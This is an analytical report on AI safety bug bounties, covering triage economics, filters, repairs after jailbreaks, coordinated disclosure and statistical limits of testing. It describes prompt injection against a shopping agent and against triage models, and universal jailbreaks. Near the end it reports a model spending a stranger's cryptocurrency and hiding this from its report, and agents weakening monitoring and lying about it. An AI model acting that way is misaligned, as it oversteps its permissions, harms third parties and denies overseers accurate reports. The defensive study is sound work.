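Suppose the shopping agent's owner receives 1,000 reports, each takes 45 minutes to check, and 50 are valid. Triage takes 750 hours, or 15 per valid report. If 4,000 reports arrive and still only 50 are valid, triage takes 3,000 hours, or 60 per valid report.

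Now suppose the owner has a filter that keeps 95% of valid reports and 10% of invalid ones.

| | Reports to check | Hours of checking | Valid reports found | Hours per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reports, no filter | 1,000 | 750 | 50 | 15 |
| 4,000 reports, no filter | 4,000 | 3,000 | 50 | 60 |
| 4,000 reports, with filter | About 443 | About 332 | 47 or 48 | About 7 |

The filter saves almost 2,700 hours and loses two or three valid reports. That is a good trade if the lost reports describe minor flaws, but a filter is most likely to reject unusual reports, and one of them might describe the worst flaw of the year. If the triager spent 150 hours checking 200 rejected reports, she would have only about a one-in-seven chance of finding any of the valid ones. She could learn more about the filter's mistakes by sending 100 old, confirmed reports through it and counting how many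 it rejects. Participants should also be able to appeal rejections.

The filter hardly helps when many of the reports are good, because the owner still has to repair the weaknesses they describe. Suppose 2,000 of the 4,000 reports are valid. The filter passes about 1,900 of them, and triage time falls to less than an hour per valid report. In the owner's earlier budget, each separate weakness accounted for 12 valid reports and took 80 hours to repair. At that rate, the owner now has about 158 weaknesses, which would take one engineer about 12,700 hours, or more than six years, to repair. The owner would do better to hire engineers, stop paying for minor flaws, or close the bounty for a few weeks.

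### Remedies and who pays for them

An entry fee deters people who send reports in bulk. If a careless sender has a 1% chance of earning $500 from each report, a $20 deposit, refunded only for valid reports, turns an expected gain of $5 into an expected loss of about $15. Somebody who is right 30% of the time still expects to earn $136 per report. But a customer who notices an unwanted purchase is unlikely to pay $20 to tell the owner, and some people with good findings can't easily pay across borders. Stenberg rejected fees for curl partly for these reasons, and because handling refunds and complaints would create more work. A deposit also gives the operator a small reason to reject reports.

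Reputation limits burden honest participants less once they have a record. HackerOne lowers the reputation of people whose reports operators close as not applicable, but Stenberg found that this hardly worried newcomers, who could open another account. GitHub allows people without a sufficient record up to four initial reports, and someone who is right 30% of the time has a 24% chance of being wrong all four times. The limit is harsher for AI flaws because a talented jailbreaker, such as the lawyer who was Gray Swan's best early participant, may have no history of finding software bugs.

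Limiting how many reports a newcomer can have open at once seems fairer than limiting the total, since each decision frees a place for another report. Curl has a similar limit for proposed code changes, allowing each contributor two at a time, according to Stenberg's weekly note of 24 October 2026. People with many accounts can still get around such limits.

A private tier gives proven participants quicker answers, but it doesn't shorten the public queue unless the operator also limits or filters public reports. If the best triagers move to the private tier, an honest newcomer may wait longer. GitHub reduces this unfairness by publishing how to get into its private programme, so nobody needs a personal connection. The shopping agent's owner could go further and pay newcomers the private rate for any critical flaw, because a stolen payment costs customers the same whoever reports the flaw.

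Requiring proof is probably the best first step in sorting reports of hijacks. The participant supplies the page, the user's request and the expected purchase in a form that the owner's computers can run, and a program checks the order history after 20 tries. A made-up crash or an edited screenshot would fail this check. Stenberg wrote that producing a good demonstration used to be a really complicated part of the work, but with AI it now takes a prompt or two. This helps honest newcomers, but a working demonstration no longer shows that a person has thought about whether the flaw matters. Some honest people, such as a shopper who saw the agent misbehave once, can't supply a demonstration and need an unpaid channel with lower requirements.

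A model could do much of the repetitive work of triage, such as rerunning attacks, grouping similar reports and shortening long ones. Shortening would help with Stenberg's complaint that machine-written reports run to hundreds of lines. A model's judgement of severity is less reliable. Of 45 reports about curl from Anthropic's scanner, 41 identified a real problem, but only five were right to call it a vulnerability. Stenberg found that human reporters also struggle with this distinction. The owner could let a model rank reports but require a person to approve each rejection, at least until tests on old reports show how often the model is wrong.

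Reports about prompt injection pose another danger, because each contains instructions written to hijack an AI model, and the model doing the triage has to read them. A participant could add a line telling the model to mark the report as critical or to reveal other people's unpublished findings. The triage model should therefore see one report at a time and have no power to approve payments.

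## Fixing the failures and telling others about them

The engineer who gets the tulip report can change the shopping agent's permissions, the product around it, the filters on what it reads and writes, or the model itself. If none of these works quickly enough, the owner can switch the agent off.

### What a repair can change

The fastest fix is usually to take away a permission. For example, the owner could stop the agent from paying until the shopper confirms the order. Hidden text could still fool the agent, but it could no longer spend money by itself. The shopper loses some convenience, and after fifty confirmations she may stop reading them. The payment software should write the confirmation and list what is actually in the basket, because a hijacked agent might leave the tulips off the list.

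A bigger product change would let the agent read only a feed of names, prices and delivery dates instead of whole web pages. This would remove most of the places to hide instructions, but the agent could no longer use shops without a feed.

A filter leaves the product unchanged but blocks some harmless requests. Suppose the agent handles 100,000 requests a day, 20 of which are attacks. A filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests will stop 19 attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests each day.

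Anthropic accepted a much greater drawback when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, so users could still get an answer. Anthropic then rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists gained little. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally caught dangerous requests but gave no figure for how many it missed, so it is hard to tell whether the change reduced safety.

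Operators can also hide a filter from users. Anthropic hid some of Fable 5's safeguards because this let it aim them more narrowly and release them sooner. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it apologised and called this the wrong trade-off. Hidden filters can also mislead bounty participants, who may report a filter's effects as flaws in the model.

Retraining the model can make it less likely to follow an attacker's instructions on a web page, however they are worded. But retraining is slow, only the model's supplier can do it, and it may change the model's behaviour in unintended ways. More training data does not guarantee a better result either, and in the small test, the agent retrained on more attacks was easier to hijack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automating part of the search for flaws in the Atlas browser,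 using reinforcement learning to find attacks so that the flaws can be patched before criminals use them.

Withdrawing a model stops the attacks, but it also stops all legitimate use. On 12 June, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

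The flaw was probably too minor to justify this. Amazon's method got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Katie Moussouris, who saw a copy of Amazon's findings, also thought the prompts supported defensive work.

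Anthropic added a new filter to fix this, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### Checking that the weakness is gone

The 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported, so the filter might do much worse against a variation. To check, an operator needs attacks its engineers have not seen.

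Suppose the shopping agent's owner has 12 reports of the weakness behind the tulip purchase. The owner gives eight to the engineers and holds back four, then asks people who know how the repair works to write new attacks, and finally runs 1,000 ordinary purchases. The invented results below show what the owner should look for.

| Test | Before repair | New filter | Purchase check |
|---|---|---|---|
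| Eight attacks the engineers saw | 50% succeed | 0% | 2% |
| Four attacks held back | 50% succeed | 35% | 2% |
| New attacks by people who know the repair | 50% succeed | 45% | 4% |
| Ordinary purchases wrongly stopped | 0% | 3% | 1% |

The filter mostly recognizes the wording of eight reports. An owner who reran only the attacks in those reports would have preferred it to the purchase check. The purchase check compares each order with the shopper's request, so it depends much less on how an attacker phrases the hidden text. The attacks that still succeed may involve vague requests, such as "something nice for my mother", which an order of tulips would satisfy.

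The owner should keep all these attacks and rerun them whenever the supplier updates the model. The owner could also pay people to get past the fix. But if only the original finder can earn that money, she has a reason to leave a second attack out of her first report.

Sometimes it is better to redesign a safeguard than to patch it. In 2025, government testers found a universal jailbreak that got past Anthropic's filters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of just blocking that jailbreak.

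### The government testers' reports of 2025

In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI to look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It found two that could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where she had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with a hijack of the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

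The fix was probably quicker because the attack needed conventional software bugs as well as a hijacked agent, so OpenAI could block it by repairing ordinary code, without making the model resist every hidden instruction. OpenAI did not specify what it changed, and the one-day figure is its own. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements but refers readers to the companies' posts for details.

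Britain's AI Security Institute tested the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May to August. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The institute's dozen or more reports led to repairs that included changes to the product, corrections to how OpenAI enforced its policies, and extra training for the filters. Some flaws were gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI also tested its monitoring against a set of universal jailbreaks the institute had found.

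By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the institute's testing, but the institute concluded that OpenAI would probably notice a real attacker and eventually ban the account. The following year, the institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in GPT-5.6.

Outsiders' reports can also lead to quick repairs. On 4 June 2026, the security company Zenity told OpenAI about a flaw that let an attacker run a hidden agent with access to services already connected. OpenAI had fixed it by 8 June, according to SecurityWeek. But many outsiders have only an e-mail address, whereas government testers met regularly with OpenAI's technical teams. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step instructions for a chemical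 weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the only response was an automated reply.

### When one flaw affects many companies

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the company, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. If several companies' products have the same flaw, a coordinator can tell them all at once and agree with them on a date before which nobody publishes. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this for software since 1988.

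Transferable flaws make this harder. A participant who breaks one model often doesn't know which others are vulnerable, and each developer needs its own repair. If ten developers each have an independent 80% chance of finishing within 45 days, the chance that all ten finish is 11%. Almost any publication date will therefore leave some model exposed. Telling more companies also raises the risk of a leak. If each of the ten has a 2% chance of leaking the attack, the chance that at least one leaks it is 18%.

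Developers can update a model that runs on their own servers for everyone at once, but people may keep using old copies of an open-weight model for years. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

Often, though, finders have to contact each company themselves, and unpaid ones may well stop after the first. The disclosure programme that Anthropic closed in May 2026 encouraged people to report shared vulnerabilities to other AI companies, but asked them to send each company a separate report. Filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

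Developers could also tell each other about failures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement.

The shopping agent's owner can limit what the agent may buy while waiting for the supplier to repair the model. This protects the owner's customers but not those of other companies that use the same model.

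### One form for many recipients

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (March 2025) proposed a centre that would send standard flaw reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released on 1 July 2026, is an attempt to build part of this.

To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations, incident databases and others. They found five problems:

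- Many AI researchers did not know that the systems existed or what would happen to a report. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously.
- It was often unclear which flaws a system accepted, and different systems sorted flaws into incompatible categories.
- Forms asked for very different amounts of information, from 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on one run by the research organisation MITRE. Most left out details that developers need, such as whether the person used the model through its own website or another company's product.
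- Reports rarely reached other affected companies, and there was little evidence that developers shared them with competitors.
- Few systems explained what to do about material that is illegal to possess.

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to act on. As a compromise, the FLARE-AI form requires six fields but allows up to 30. The first three questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow.

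The software then writes the report in a standard machine-readable format and suggests developers, coordinators and databases to send it to, based on the model and the flaw. The finder chooses among them, or downloads the report and sends it herself. FLARE-AI does not store the report by default. A report on the tulip flaw could go to the agent's owner, the model's supplier and CERT/CC in one step. CERT/CC's staff could then look for the same weakness in other products, contact the companies affected and issue a public identifier for the flaw, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

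There is little evidence yet of how well this works. At its release, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers had tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and Longpre and colleagues fixed the problems these testers noticed, such as unclear terms. The team has not yet measured whether the tool increases reporting or speeds up triage. An easier form could also make things worse, because one worthless report could waste the time of a dozen triagers instead of one.

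### Publication and secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that current confidentiality agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public. The agreement for OpenAI's biological bounty covers all findings, and Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without consent, even after they are fixed. Neither programme clearly lets a participant warn another developer whose model has the same flaw. A company that faces no deadline can put off a difficult repair, and fear of lawsuits may discourage it from acknowledging the report.

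Keeping an attack secret may not even stop criminals from finding it. Research by Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. When attacks can be found this way, other people will probably find some of the same ones.

Operators have a good reason to delay publishing an attack, because publication lets people use it who could never have found it themselves. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks takes this into account. It gives a technique that is already public the highest score for discoverability, while one that a trusted finder keeps confidential can score zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore make it more severe. The argument also applies to some repaired jailbreaks, because a small change may make them work again, or they may still work on another company's model. It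 is a much weaker reason to hide that a repaired jailbreak ever existed.

Anthropic's disclosure rules vary. When it finds a vulnerability in another organisation's software, it aims to share details publicly with defenders after 30 days if the vulnerability is serious and 45 days if it is not, or after a patch comes out. It may wait longer if there is a compelling security reason. Its unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no confidentiality agreement, and participants can publish once they and Anthropic agree on the timing. Only the biological programme has no end date for secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension. Another possible reason is that a company can't take back instructions for a biological weapon once they are public. That would justify withholding the instructions and the prompt indefinitely,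 but not the number of jailbreaks or how long each repair took.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep prompts and harmful answers secret but let participants describe the failure in general terms after it is fixed or a set period has passed. Participants could also tell governments and other affected developers. A hijack that costs customers money does not need to stay secret permanently, so the shopping agent's owner could adopt these terms with a 45-day limit, which it could extend once by giving its reasons in writing.

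Gray Swan kept most of the attacks from its prompt injection contest private. According to Dziemian and colleagues, it offers to run the full benchmark on request, so developers can get a score without receiving the attacks. But outsiders can't check whether the attacks are varied or the scoring is right.

Government institutes are well placed to receive secret findings because they can compare models from competing companies. But the suspension of Fable 5 gives companies a reason to be wary of sharing them. An agreed severity scale would help because officials could use it to see whether a jailbreak gives an attacker anything that weaker models don't already provide.

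Finally, some evidence is illegal to possess or send, whatever the participant's intentions. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, saving a copy as proof may be a crime, even if the material is synthetic. In the survey, only one of the 12 reporting forms gave guidance on this, although Google directs people to a separate channel for illegal content. FLARE-AI stops the normal report and tells the person which authorities to contact. The operator of an image bounty should exclude attempts to generate this material from the bounty's scope, tell participants never to attach it to a report, and publish the right contact before the bounty opens.

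## Judging what the results show

OpenAI's public safety bounty had rewarded six reports by early June 2026, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, counted two within days of the launch. The average payment was $500 at first and $250 later, so the six reports probably earned about $2,000 in total. That would buy about 13 hours of a specialist's time at the rate in the shopping agent's budget. Bugcrowd shows a running total, so the count may well have risen since. Six reports could mean that OpenAI's agents are hard to hijack or that very few people tried to hijack them.

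The count is also hard to turn into a rate because it is unclear when the programme started. The forum post gives July 2025, but OpenAI announced the programme on 25 March 2026. The post's author may have confused it with the private biological bounty that OpenAI opened on 17 July 2025, or OpenAI may have run the safety programme privately before announcing it. The payments give some support to the second explanation. The $250 average covers the three months to early June, which includes the whole period since the public launch. The minimum payment is also $250, so every payment in those three months must have been $250. The two reports that Quinn counted averaged $500, so OpenAI probably paid for at least one of them before March, unless Bugcrowd calculates its averages differently.

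If the six reports came in since the public launch, they average about 2.6 a month. If they came in since July 2025, they average about one every seven or eight weeks. OpenAI's security bounty has been much busier. A day after it opened, Fortune (2023) counted 14 flaws, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* gave a total of 409 by late March 2026, or 11 to 12 a month. However, the security bounty covers more kinds of system and had a top reward 13 times as high.

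### Four explanations for a low count

| Explanation | What else one would expect to see | Evidence on OpenAI's safety bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | Skilled people spend many hours and fail | Outsiders still found flaws in its agents, including the one Zenity reported in June |
| Few participants | Few reports arrive, good or bad | The top reward is $7,500 and typical payments are far lower |
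| Narrow rules | Many reports describe real failures that are out of scope | The rules exclude jailbreaks and most unreliable prompt injections |
| Strict judging | An outside reviewer would accept many rejected reports | OpenAI decides the rewards at its own discretion |

The public evidence for strong safeguards is weaker than the forum post suggests, because the rules and the pay would keep the number of safety reports low even if the agents were easy to hijack. Moving reports to the security programme may also lower that number, even if nobody rejects them. According to the post, OpenAI does not show which reports it accepts or why, so outsiders cannot check its judging.

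Some invented percentages show how little a low count proves. Suppose an observer initially thinks the agents are equally likely to be robust or weak. She would expect a count this low 90% of the time if they were robust, and 60% of the time if they were weak. The six reports should then raise her confidence that the agents are robust from 50% to 60%. Now suppose OpenAI showed that skilled people had spent 5,000 hours attacking the agents under generous rules. She might expect so few successes against weak agents only 5% of the time, and her confidence would rise to about 95%. OpenAI could therefore make the six reports much more informative by publishing the number of participants, their hours and the reasons for rejections.

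A large count is somewhat easier to interpret, since each confirmed report describes a real flaw. But it does not show that one company's product is worse than another's, because the count also depends on how many people take part. Based on the relationship that Maillart and colleagues found in software bounties, a programme with ten times as many participants would find nearly 13 times as many bugs. A falling count is ambiguous too. In the typical programme they studied, discoveries in the 26th week would be about 27% of those in the first, partly because participants move on to newer programmes. A 70% fall after six months may therefore mean that a company has fixed many flaws, or only that its bounty has followed the usual pattern.

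### What 3,000 failed attempts prove

If a system fails in 0.1% of independent attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 attempts is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. So a tester who sees none can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For any large number of attempts *n* with no failures, this upper limit is about 3/*n*.

The shopping agent's owner could use this to check ordinary purchases. If it draws 3,000 requests at random from the agent's traffic and finds no wrong purchase, the result is still compatible with almost 100 wrong purchases a day when the agent handles 100,000 requests a day. To get the limit down to one a day, the owner would have to check about 300,000 requests. Maillart and colleagues note that software researchers had recognised by 1989 that the testing time needed grows in inverse proportion to the target failure rate. The checkers also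 have to notice the failures. If they miss one wrong purchase in five, the limit from 3,000 requests rises from about 0.1% to about 0.125%.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that they represent what the system will face later. People who attack a system on purpose break both assumptions.

Attackers' attempts are not independent because people reuse ideas. Suppose 30 participants each try 100 wordings of a different idea, and every attempt fails. If the wording hardly matters, the owner has tested 30 ideas instead of 3,000, and can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 9.5% of such ideas would work. Attackers also learn from their failures, so their 3,000th attempt may be much better than their first.

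The attempts are also unrepresentative, because a later attacker looks for an attack that works and then repeats it, rather than picking at random from those already tried. A safeguard that stopped 3,000 attacks could fail every time someone uses the next one, so "a failure rate below 0.1%" is meaningless as a forecast. In Anthropic's public demo, nobody got all eight forbidden answers in the first five days, and then four people did. A null result from a bounty is better stated as effort, such as "40 biologists spent 2,000 hours and found nothing", with a description of what the participants could see and would have earned.

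Software testers have borrowed a related method from ecology. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes Marcel Böhme's comparison of testing a program to sampling insects and other arthropods in a rain forest. Each test shows some kind of behaviour, and some kinds remain undiscovered. In its simplest form, the Good-Turing estimator divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests to estimate the chance that the next test will show a new kind. If 3,000 random tests of the shopping agent showed 12 kinds exactly once, that chance would be about 12/3,000, or 0.4%. If none of those tests exposed an error, any error would be a new kind of behaviour, so 0.4% would also be an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next test exposes one. This limit is looser than 0.1%, but the method also shows whether testing is still finding anything new. It has the same weakness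 against attackers, because it describes only the next test of the same sort.

### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

When testers do find flaws, the overlap between their findings gives some idea of how many remain. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in the shopping agent, another team working separately finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 flaws, or 30%. If it found the same share of all flaws, its 30 must be 30% of the total, so the total is

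40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together, the teams know of 58 flaws (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves an estimated 42 undiscovered. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture because they use it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then seeing how many they catch again.

The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose the agent has 310 flaws. Ten are so obvious that both teams find them all. The other 300 are hard, and the first team finds 30 of them and the second finds 20. If their searches are independent, they will have about two hard flaws in common. The lists then have 40 and 30 flaws with 12 in common, as before, and the estimate is still 100. But 252 flaws remain undiscovered, not the 42 that the estimate implies. The ten easy flaws created most of the overlap and made the second team's search look far more thorough than it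 was.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If one team specialises in web pages and the other in uploaded pictures, they will share few findings even if each has found nearly everything in its own area. If a triager fails to recognise four of the shared flaws as duplicates, the overlap falls to eight and the estimate rises to 150. Since two differently worded jailbreaks often can't be matched with any confidence, an operator should calculate the total under both a strict and a loose definition of a duplicate. Even if all the assumptions hold, chance leaves the original example with a 95% interval of roughly 65 to 130, using a standard approximation.

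In a contest with many participants, the operator can compare the flaws that only one person found with those that exactly two people found. *STADS* (2018), which applies these ecological methods to software, gives the Chao2 estimate of the total as

*S* + *Q*₁² / (2*Q*₂)

where *S* is the number of known flaws, *Q*₁ the number found by one participant and *Q*₂ the number found by two. With 58 known flaws, of which 24 had one finder and 12 had two, the estimate is 58 + 576/24, or 82. It is a lower bound on the total, and becomes an unbiased estimate only if the flaws with one finder or none are about equally hard to find. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses a similar formula to estimate how many distinct units of a language model's prompt its sampling has not reached, likewise warns that the result errs low.

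Bounties usually fail to collect the data this requires. If only the first finder earns money, someone who learns that a flaw is already known has no reason to report it, so the operator never sees the overlap. Paying later finders a small share would also help here, provided the operator records who found each flaw independently.

### Measures worth publishing

The number of reports and the total paid are the easiest figures to publish, but they are weak evidence about safety. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses six measures for an automated attack system, including the number of unique confirmed flaws per unit of time, the number of threat categories covered, and how much each flaw differs from known attacks. The system has a fixed limit on queries, and experts check a sample of its findings for false positives.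 Both practices would make a bounty's results more informative, since readers can interpret a count better when they know how much effort went into it.

Organizers also need to show whether a bounty's findings led to repairs. The four measures below would be a good start. The results are invented, except for the cost, which comes from the shopping agent's sample budget.

| Measure | Calculation | Shopping agent | How it can mislead |
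|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hours to first success | Hours spent by all experts up to success or giving up, divided by the number who succeeded | 155 hours / 2 = 77.5 hours | Experts differ in skill and in what they can see |
| Cost per new kind of flaw | Cost before repairs, divided by separate weaknesses | $236,000 / 15 = about $15,700 | The owner can count one weakness as several |
| Share fixed | Weaknesses that pass tests with unseen attacks, divided by all confirmed ones | 9 / 15 = 60% | A serious flaw counts the same as a trivial one |
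| Recurrence in the next model | Fixed weaknesses that reappear, divided by all those retested | 3 / 9 = 33% | The supplier may have trained the new model on the old attacks |

Estimates of how long it takes to break a system have to include the hours spent by people who failed. In the example, five experts had up to 40 hours each. Two succeeded, after 10 and 25 hours, and three gave up after 40. Averaging only the successes gives 17.5 hours, which makes the agent look far easier to break than it was. In Anthropic's test of its final filters, the one participant who succeeded needed 30 hours, while all participants together spent about 1,736. An operator should report both figures, because a criminal might be as skilled as the successful participant or closer to the others.

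Measuring cost per new kind of flaw keeps an operator from making a contest look cheap by counting reworded versions of the same flaw. Excluding repairs, the sample contest would cost about $1,300 per valid report but twelve times as much per separate weakness. The owner should also look at the cost of the latest few weaknesses, because the average can hide a rise. If the first ten cost $60,000 and the next five cost $176,000, the cost per weakness has risen from $6,000 to about $35,000.

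The share of confirmed flaws that have been fixed should be measured at a set time, such as 90 days after confirmation, with a separate figure for serious flaws. Otherwise an owner could fix nine trivial flaws, leave six that let attackers steal money, and report that it fixed 60%. An operator can raise this share by refusing to confirm flaws it doesn't know how to fix, so it should also publish how many reports it rejected for that reason.

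Checking whether a weakness recurs in later models is probably the best test of whether a company has learned anything general. In 0DIN's tests, the number of known jailbreaks that worked fell from 130 to 11 across successive Claude models. This would be stronger evidence of progress if Anthropic had never seen the attacks, since a company can train a model to refuse particular wordings. The shopping agent's owner could ask an outsider to keep a few attacks on each weakness secret and run them only when a new model arrives.

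### What participants are likely to miss

A bounty is unlikely to find very rare failures. Suppose the agent sends a customer's address to the wrong shop once in a million requests. If 500 participants each make 100 requests, there is about a 5% chance that any of them will see the failure, and whoever does will struggle to reproduce it and get paid. The agent's customers will run into it about once every ten days. The owner is more likely to discover the problem by monitoring deliveries and complaints than by raising the reward.

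Slow harms are hard to see in a single conversation. The agent might gradually steer shoppers towards more expensive products, raising the average purchase from $50 to $51. A participant who buys a $51 bouquet has nothing to report. If purchases typically vary by $40 around the average, the owner would need about 25,000 shoppers with the agent and 25,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Bounty participants can't run that experiment. Loneliness or a loss of trust in news would take even longer to measure, and researchers would have to decide what to count.

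Hidden tendencies are harmful behaviors that a model does not show on demand. One might appear only during a long task, when the model's input suggests that nobody is watching, or after a particular trigger. A three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be any of a trillion sequences. A model that misbehaves when asked to may only be following instructions, so its response does not establish a hidden tendency. The forum post proposes that companies pay for reports of harmful scheming, such as a model blackmailing its user. A company could do that for cases that users come across in ordinary work, but a large reward would also encourage people to prompt a model to scheme, and a triager may be unable to tell those cases from spontaneous ones.

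According to a summary on SecurityWeek's site, an OpenAI model that had no funds for a coding task spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet, then left this out of its report. Few participants would have thought to look for such behaviour, and anyone who read only the final report would have missed it. Finding it requires records of what the model did, preferably across thousands of ordinary tasks.

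Participants cannot test a model that a company uses only internally. SecurityWeek mentions two cases inside a company in which agents treated ordinary coding requests as approval to weaken monitoring, and one of the agents was untruthful about it. A public bounty for this sort of failure may get no reports, however large the reward, because only employees or evaluators with access to the company's systems could see it.

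### One layer among several

Bounties are usually defended as one check among several. Staff test the model first, specialists attack it, the company monitors its use, and the bounty catches some of the failures that remain. OpenAI's security work follows this pattern, since Pogorelec describes the company's security bounty as a complement to its engineers' own searches.

Extra layers of testing help less when they tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose staff tests, a specialist team and a bounty each miss 20 of 100 flaws. If their misses are independent, on average fewer than one flaw gets past all three. If they all miss the same 20, the second and third layers catch nothing new. If no layer can detect five of the flaws and the other misses are independent, between five and six get through on average, and another bounty would still miss those five.

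Some evidence suggests that the methods miss different problems. Hack the Pentagon found flaws that earlier penetration tests had missed, and expert red teamers broke one of Anthropic's filter systems after bounty participants had failed to. Both examples support using more than one kind of tester. But they involve failures that a person can provoke from outside, so they aren't evidence that these methods would catch slow harms or problems with internal models. OpenAI's searches for security vulnerabilities don't address those risks either.

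An operator can measure what its own bounty adds. The shopping agent's owner could make a dated record of every flaw that staff and specialists found before the bounty opened, then count the serious flaws that only participants report. It could also plant 20 known weaknesses in a test copy of the agent and see which methods find them, though people tend to plant flaws they already know how to look for. The forum post suggests that companies study how much their safety bounties help, since they may help very little. If participants report only two new minor flaws in a year and triage takes half of a safety engineer's time, the engineer would be more useful doing other safety work.

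The reply also holds only if another layer exists to catch each failure the bounty misses. The shopping agent's owner should be able to name the person who reviews complaints for rare errors, the team that compares spending with and without the agent, and the evaluators who have examined the supplier's model during long tasks. Many small companies will have nobody in at least one of those roles, so even a bounty that works well will leave them unprotected against the failures the missing people would have caught.

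## What governments can do with bounties

Governments have reason to look for AI failures because they buy AI systems and their citizens use commercial ones. A government can run bounties on its own systems, help pay for contests, require testing in its contracts, require companies to accept outsiders' reports, or protect the people who send them. The United States has tried or considered all of these, but has announced more than it has carried out.

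### The law that ordered an AI bounty

In July 2023, Senator Mike Rounds introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Bug Bounty Act of 2023* in the U.S. Senate. It would have given the Pentagon's chief AI officer 180 days to develop a bounty for the "foundational" AI products the department was adopting. The bill did not define those products or mention money. AIP (2023), which tracks science bills, lists no further action on it.

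Rounds tried again in October with three other senators, including Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023* added a definition but made the bounty depend on funding from Congress. The first bill would have required every Pentagon contract to allow for participation in the bounty, but the second required this only "as may be appropriate".

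By then both chambers had passed versions of the annual defence bill that included an AI bounty, according to Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2023). The provision became law on 22 December 2023 as section 1542 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024, reproduced in U.S. Congress' *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023). The section's wording is very close to the October bill's.

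Section 1542 gave the chief AI officer until 19 June 2024 to develop a bounty for foundation models "being integrated into the missions and operations" of the department. It defines a foundation model as an adaptive generative model, trained on a broad set of unlabelled data, that can do different tasks with minimal fine-tuning. This definition covers a model like the one behind ChatGPT but excludes a program that only recognises tanks in photographs, even if that program's mistakes could be dangerous.

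The law requires the officer to develop a bounty if there is money, but only permits the officer to carry it out. The department can also adopt a model without putting it through the bounty. The law sets no rewards, does not define a bug, and requires no public results. It does require a briefing to the congressional defence committees within a year. The department could therefore have complied by writing a plan and briefing the committees on it, without paying anyone for a report.

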